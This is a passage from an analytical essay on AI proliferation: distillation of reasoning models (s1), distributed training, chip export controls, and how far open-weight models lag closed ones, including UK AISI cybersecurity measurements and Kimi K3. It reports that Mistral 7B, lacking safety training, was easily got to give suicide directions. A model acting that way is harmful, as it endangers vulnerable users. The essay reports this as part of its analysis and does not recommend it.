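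The same issue covered a smaller and more surprising result. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long chains of thought. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

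They also used a trick called budget forcing. When the model tries to stop thinking, the software blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait", and the model often goes on to catch its own mistake. With this, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, against 26.7% for the Qwen model they started with. It rose from 84.0% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. That is well below R1 and o1, especially on AIME, as Clark noted. (AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.)

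The choice of examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME, while training on the full 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and did about as well as training on the selected 1,000. Clark expected "tens of thousands" of interesting reasoning models in 2025 as people tried different mixes.

### How much is guaranteed

s1's chains of thought came from Gemini, a closed model, which complicates Clark's argument. Google had put its reasoning model online in December 2024, a month before R1, and its API returned the reasoning along with the answer. So the leak Clark described already existed before R1, and it came from a company that controlled its own platform. s1 would have been much harder to make if every closed developer had hidden its chains of thought and R1 had been closed too.

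Open weights still matter because nobody can withdraw R1, whereas Google could hide Gemini's reasoning tomorrow. R1's samples were also better for training. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini chains of thought with ones from R1, trained again in the same way, and got a significantly better model. A developer that does show its model's reasoning can do little to prevent copying on this scale, since 59,000 questions is a plausible number for a business customer and 1,000 is trivial.

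The need for a capable base model is the larger limit on the claim that proliferation is "guaranteed". Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that their 1,000 examples only activated this ability. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in those examples were correct, which supports their view because a model learning mathematics from them would also learn many errors. It seems more likely that s1 learned a habit of writing at length, checking its work and going back, and applied it to what it already knew.

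If so, the figure of seven chip-hours understates the compute needed. It covers only the last and smallest step, which follows a very large one that Alibaba paid for and then released the results of for free. The large step is also the one that governments can still monitor. Reasoning models that take this little compute to make will therefore spread only as far as companies keep releasing strong base models, a business decision that could change.

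Copying a reasoner also doesn't push the frontier forward. Guo and colleagues wrote of their own work that distillation is economical, but that going "beyond the boundaries of intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. R1 did guarantee that anyone with a decent open model and modest hardware could permanently have reasoning of roughly the early 2025 standard. That is a big change, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that every later advance will also spread.

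### Training across scattered computers

Watching large data centres is a natural way for a government to control who trains base models, but Clark had long doubted that it would keep working. *Import AI 311* ran the headline "Distributed GPT busts the political economy of AI" (Clark, 2022), and *Import AI 349* ran "Distributed training breaks AI policy" (Clark, 2023).

Training a model over the internet is difficult because each computer works on its own share of the data and must keep exchanging its changes to the weights with the others. Connections inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but internet connections are much slower. In issue 320, from March 2023, Clark described how the startup Together fine-tuned OpenChatKit, an open imitation of ChatGPT with 20 billion parameters, on computers spread across the internet. Together compressed the exchanges, which cut the traffic from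 172 terabytes to 1.95 terabytes. The run went 93.2% as fast as it would have on a data-centre network with a hundred times the bandwidth. Clark thought this made AI harder to govern, although Together was fine-tuning a model that another group had already built.

Prime Intellect, the startup behind SYNTHETIC-1, used the same approach to train a 1-billion-parameter model, released in August 2024, and the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, released that December. Clark predicted in issue 393 that a run with 30 billion parameters would follow by April 2025. In *Import AI 409* he declared the prediction confirmed because Prime Intellect had started training the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2. He argued that most AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train a powerful model. If distributed training produces good models, "loose federations" could pool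 their chips to train them too.

Clark was right about the date and the size, but INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence than it looks because it was a reinforcement learning run, which starts from a model that somebody has already trained. Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers because much of the work consists of generating trial answers, which machines can do separately. So the recipe DeepSeek published weakens control of chips for the reasoning stage, but much less for training the base model.

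Clark next predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. The headline of *ImportAI 449*, from March 2026, mentions a "72B distributed training run", so he seems to have been right about the size and perhaps a few months early. The largest runs Clark mentions grew tenfold in the four months to December 2024, about threefold in the next four, and then little more than twofold in eleven. (The number of parameters is a crude measure, since the computing power a run needs also depends on how much data it uses.)

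These runs were also small by industry standards. INTELLECT-2 had 18 contributors when Clark wrote about it. The same issue covered Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on 8,192 chips, and Clark called the model competitive but not world-leading. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-2 openly and published a dashboard of its progress, so a regulator could have contacted the company. A group that wanted to stay hidden could use similar methods, but it would have to find the chips without advertising for them.

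### Amodei and Ball on export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Within about a week of R1's release, two writers argued that it had strengthened the case for these restrictions. One was Clark's colleague Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei agreed with Clark that the reasoning stage is easy to copy. He thought R1 had probably been "very cheap" to make once DeepSeek had its base model. But he called the moment a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly. Reinforcement learning of this kind was new, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. Few would be able to follow once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

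Amodei also thought that people had misread DeepSeek's low costs. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on a better model, so more efficient methods make chips more valuable. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, some of which it could have bought legally before export rules tightened. Amodei expected that AI that surpasses nearly all humans at nearly everything would need millions of chips, and thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth but not ten or a hundred billion.

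Dean Ball (2025), then a research fellow at George Mason University, conceded more to Clark's side in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*. He wrote that the methods behind reasoning models are just algorithms, and that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". In his view, export controls were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score, and their purpose was to limit how much AI China can run, because productivity and military strength come from serving a model to millions of people. He also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks until models could do truly dangerous things, such as carry out large autonomous cyberattacks.

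Neither argument really refutes Clark, because Amodei and Ball wanted to stop a rival state from having as much AI as the United States. A shortage of chips does limit a country that wants to run millions of copies of a model, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from running a distilled Qwen on a laptop. Clark's pessimism about that kind of misuse holds up well, and neither essay answers it.

Pangu Ultra is a small piece of evidence against relying on chip controls forever, because Huawei trained it on its own Ascend chips, which Amodei had called substantially less capable than Nvidia's best. Clark pointed out that Huawei designs the chips in China but uses parts from abroad, and he repeated rumours that the Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured them. If that is right, export controls could restrict the supply of Chinese chips too.

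### The dispute over distillation

The control Clark thought remained was over models' outputs, and DeepSeek is a hard test of it. He wrote in issue 399 that DeepSeek was "widely thought" to have trained partly on o1's chains of thought, which seems to conflict with his earlier point that OpenAI hid them. Ball thought the chances were "strong" that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, because its V3 model often identified itself as an OpenAI model. Amodei took no position on this.

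In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek replied that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It said some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had not included on purpose. That would explain the mistaken identity just as well as deliberate copying would, so Ball's evidence does little to show which happened. Even accidental copying would make it hard for AI companies to control who trains on their models' outputs, because once millions of people paste a chatbot's answers onto the web, anybody who trains on the web gets some of them.

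If DeepSeek deliberately copied OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI failed to keep them from a competitor even though it ran its own API and hid o1's chains of thought. That would support Clark's view that this control is weak, and it would mean that a closed model's capabilities can spread through its API even if no one releases the weights. If DeepSeek did most of the work itself, guarding outputs more closely would not have held it back much. R1-Zero makes this second possibility plausible, because DeepSeek got strong reasoning from its base model without any example chains of thought.

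Closed developers may still be able to slow proliferation by guarding their models' outputs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 72.6% on AIME when trained on R1's samples and 47.0% without them, so a company that can't get samples from the strongest closed model may fall well behind one that can. R1's samples can't make up that difference for long, because they train other models to roughly R1's level of reasoning, and closed developers have kept improving.

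## The gap between open-weight and closed models, from Mistral to Kimi K2

How much an open release adds to proliferation depends on how close the model comes to the best closed models of its day. Until late 2024, Import AI covered that gap unevenly, because Clark usually worked from the developer's own paper, and developers of open models often compared them only with other open models.

### Mistral and the first Qwen models

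In issue 339, from 2023, Clark covered Qwen-VL, an Alibaba model that analyses images as well as text. He thought it was notable mostly because Alibaba had released it and it came from China. It beat Flamingo, an older closed model from DeepMind, on several image tests. But its real rivals were GPT-4 with images and Google's Gemini, and Clark noted that outsiders had no good sense of how well those performed, so he couldn't tell how Qwen-VL compared with the frontier.

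That autumn the French startup Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model by tweeting a torrent link. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 342*, called it extremely good, but compared it only with other open models. It beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all of Mistral's benchmarks, and on many it beat a first-generation LLaMA almost five times its size. Clark also reported that Mistral had apparently not attempted safety training, and that people easily got the model to give directions for suicide. Some users found it more helpful than Llama 2 because it lacked this training, and Clark wrote that this makes safety work seem "more like a tax than a benefit". Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of usefulness, and some people, including criminals, can get more use from a model that refuses less than from a more capable one that refuses more.

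In December 2023 Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral, again as a torrent. Mistral claimed that it beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks (Willison, 2023, *Mixtral of experts*). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 about a year earlier, so if Mistral was right, open models had caught up with the closed models of a year before, though GPT-4 had by then been out for nine months. *Import AI 353*, from about the same time, covers a free moderation model from Meta but not Mixtral.

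### Llama 3.1 and its Chinese rivals

*Import AI 356* (Clark, 2024) gave the first clear comparison with the frontier in January 2024, when it covered DeepSeek's first large language model. The model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most English tests and every Chinese one. On tests of programming, mathematics and following instructions, it came "a distant second to GPT4". The same issue covered a set of 333 picture puzzles. GPT-4's image version solved 24% of them, and the best open model solved 1.8%.

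DeepSeek-V2 followed in May. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters on each token, so it takes less computation to run than its size suggests. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 372*, wrote that it competed with "other frontier systems", but the ones he listed were all open, and the margins were small. On a mathematics test, V2 scored 43.6% and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 42.2%. Clark also made one good prediction, that "Made in China" would become a thing for AI models as it had for electric cars.

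On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and Willison (2024) agreed in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that its benchmark scores were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, was slightly less enthusiastic in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, calling it roughly comparable to GPT-4o and the older Claude 3. By either assessment, Meta had nearly closed a gap that had been very wide in January.

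Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in July 2024, was probably the most important open model of the year up to then, but issues 379 to 382 of Import AI, from that summer, have no item on its release. Issue 380 still described the model as forthcoming, although it also covered a DeepMind result announced two days after the release.

Llama appears in those issues as a model that other people build on. In *Import AI 382*, Clark described ChipExpert, a version of Llama 3 that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned to teach chip design. On the researchers' own test, it came close to GPT-4 and beat it in a couple of cases. Clark found it ironic that China was using a Western model to train chip designers, and called Llama 3 a substitute for "the raw compute that has been denied China". So in August 2024, Meta led in open weights and Chinese groups were building on its models.

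By November this was changing. Clark (2024) reported in *Import AI 391* that the best open-weight model "might now be Chinese". The model was Hunyuan-Large, a 389-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Tencent. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and two mathematics tests, while Llama did better on a couple of harder ones. Clark warned that Chinese labs had sometimes been known to "juice their evals", but thought the paper was measured and the model probably legitimate.

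A week later, in issue 392 of Import AI (2024), Clark dropped the "might" and wrote that "the best open weight models are made in China". His example was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which approached or exceeded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on some programming tests. The Qwen team claimed only that it matched GPT-4o at coding. Clark thought the scores were probably genuine because people in the West used Qwen models too, and one of them had 26.5 million downloads. This is fairly weak evidence, since the downloads were for a different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and people download small models for many reasons besides their scores.

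Meta never regained the lead. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, outperformed both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on key benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. R1 followed a month later, and a commentator quoted in Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025) said the open-model race had been Meta's "to lose". Interconnects judged in early 2025 that Chinese labs had taken "a clear lead" in open weights, pending the release of Llama 4. Llama 4 came out that April and did not overturn that lead.

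### Kimi K2

In July 2025 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. In issue 421, Clark called it the most powerful open-weight model available. These are the scores he picked out as most important:

| Test | Kimi K2 | Anthropic's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 65.8 | 72.5 | −6.7 |
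| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.1 | 74.9 | +0.2 |
| Tau2-bench (using software tools) | 66.1 | 67.6 | −1.5 |

Clark gave most weight to SWE-bench, which he thought was the best way to evaluate coding models. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request from an open source Python project, along with the project's code as it stood at the time. The model has to edit the code to solve the problem. The edit counts as a success only if it passes the project tests that the human programmer's solution fixed, without breaking any others. On the Verified version, which has 500 tasks that human programmers checked for clarity and fairness, K2 solved roughly 33 fewer tasks than Claude 4 Opus and about 56 more than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 54.6.

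From these scores and some users' reports, Clark concluded that K2 was "a few months behind the US frontier", as DeepSeek's models had been. He didn't explain how he converted scores into months. Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus seven weeks earlier and K2 hadn't matched it at programming, so the lag there was more than seven weeks. One of the users he quoted placed K2 between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a year old. These comparisons are consistent with a lag of a few months, but also with one of ten months.

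The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* describes a test by Alibaba in which K2 solved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba's own open model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 67%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68%. All three used the same software framework, with up to 100 turns per task. By that measure, the best open model trailed by one percentage point, or five tasks.

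Lambert was more alarmed than Clark. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he wrote that China was at or near the absolute frontier and that the West was falling further behind on open models. He thought the best American open model was "maybe" Llama 4 Maverick, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all had obviously more useful models with more permissive licences. Clark commented only briefly on Meta, saying that Moonshot's choice not to compare K2 with Llama was a sign that "the latest LLaMa models are not very widely used".

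A year earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama 3.1 would be an inflection point after which most developers would "primarily use open source". That prediction has held up better than Llama's position among open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones.

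K2 also makes one of Clark's earlier explanations look too simple. In issue 391 he had written that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". He put Hunyuan-Large between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations of training compute, and many Western frontier models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. Lambert reported that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives:

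6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. So Moonshot made a clearly better model than V3 with about the same compute, and with 3 to 33 times less than Clark's range for Western models in 2024. The calculation leaves out K2's reinforcement learning, which was extensive. Lambert concluded that limits on compute slow Chinese companies down but don't stop them. That seems right, and it is consistent with Clark's guess that the same teams would be level with the closed labs if they had as many chips.

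### Points, months and flattering scores

The gap in benchmark points between two models on the same test is easy to read but depends heavily on the test's difficulty. When Clark covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored around 2%. Two models could differ a lot in mathematical skill and still get nearly the same score on a test this hard, or on one so easy that both score close to 100%.

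The alternative is to find the latest closed model that the open one has matched and count the months between their releases. This is more useful for policy, because it estimates how long society has after a capability first appears before anyone can download it. But it is a poor measure of the difference in ability, which also depends on how fast closed models are improving. Suppose closed models gain 1 point a month on some index and open models are 8 months behind, so the gap is 8 points. If progress then speeds up to 2.5 points a month, the gap grows to 12.5 points even though the lag has shrunk to 5 months.

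Tuning to benchmarks distorts both measures. A developer can train on problems that resemble the test, keep whichever version of a model scores best, or publish only the flattering results. Some SWE-bench solutions may also be in a model's training data, since they come from public projects. Scores then rise faster than general ability. Closed developers can do this too, so it narrows the apparent gap only if open developers do more of it.

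There is some evidence that benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models compare with closed ones, or at least that they did. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *DeepSeek v3* that the model's benchmarks put it level with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, but that users' reports and alternative benchmarks put it below Sonnet. Clark's remedy was to try the models and watch who used them. He quoted programmers who liked K2, and suggested that monitoring its adoption would help show how competitive it was. By the end of the year, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) described "widespread global adoption" of Chinese open-weight models. Adoption is a biased measure of capability, though, because people also choose a model for its price and licence.

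### The UK government's measurement

In *Import AI 465* (July 2026), Clark covered a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI measured how many months open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity skills. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two open models from 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

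That suggests Clark's "few months" for K2 was somewhat generous, at least for hacking. He was judging the model as a whole, mostly on its coding and tool use, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

AISI used 70 tests of narrow skills and some longer exercises, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to chain many skills to complete a whole attack. On the narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. On a range called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new.

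Clark thought this fitted the idea that open models can be "superficially quite strong" but lack some of the ability to generalise that proprietary models have, a quality people in the industry call "big model smell". He may be right, but a small difference in basic skill is enough to produce a wider gap on long tasks, such as real attacks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 67% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes them only about 36% of the time.

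Clark's main conclusion was that the gap was shrinking between the "controllable frontier" and a "lawless" one that anyone can download. AISI similarly concluded that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. The figures support this, although they cover one field and only two of the latest models. They don't show that open models are catching up in ability, because closed models may also have been improving faster in 2026 than in 2025. For a hospital trying to patch its software in time, the lag in months matters more than the gap in ability.

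### Kimi K3 and late 2026

The same issue covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just announced. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm about it in Silicon Valley and Washington. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark agreed that it typically matched or trailed those two, but he noticed some brittleness that made him suspect "benchmaxxing", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of general ability.

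Clark reacted much more strongly to K3 than he had to K2. A year earlier he had asked whether the sky was falling for American competitiveness and answered no. Now he wrote that most AI policy rests on a small number of companies whose platforms a government can regulate, and that models like K3 would "completely change this" if their developers released the weights. His tone probably changed because the closed models K3 trailed had become more dangerous, not because of the size of the gap, since K2 had also been only a few months behind.

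He also expected "a vast range of positive effects" from K3, including a boom in entrepreneurship and more "sovereign intelligence" for anyone who could run the model. He set these against "various unknown unknowns". He described the harm less specifically than the benefits, and as vaguely as the undiscovered dangerous feature he wrote about in 2023. AISI's cyber results, in the same issue, are a concrete example of what he might have had in mind.

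Few people could run K3 themselves. At 4 bits per weight, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast from the same month, Aqib Zakaria cited an estimate that running it takes about a dozen AI chips and a couple of million dollars. Most petty criminals could not afford that, but a government or a well-funded gang could. The host, Jordan Schneider, said the weights were expected on 27 July. He also said cloud companies might refuse to rent chips to hackers, which would preserve some of the control that Clark thought was disappearing.

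Smaller models have also been improving. Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, which he later ran on his MacBook, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single index can hide large differences on long tasks, so the score doesn't show that a model running on a laptop can now do what GLM-5.2 did on AISI's cyber range.

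Schneider took some comfort from K3 being "still pre-Mythos", a reference to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors. About ten weeks later, Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a comparison that Willison (2026) quoted. On 100 difficult tasks in exploiting software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, against 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never done so. These percentages are low enough that chance could change the order, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese rivals. But if the result holds up, Zhipu's GLM models went from no successes to near Mythos Preview's level in one update.
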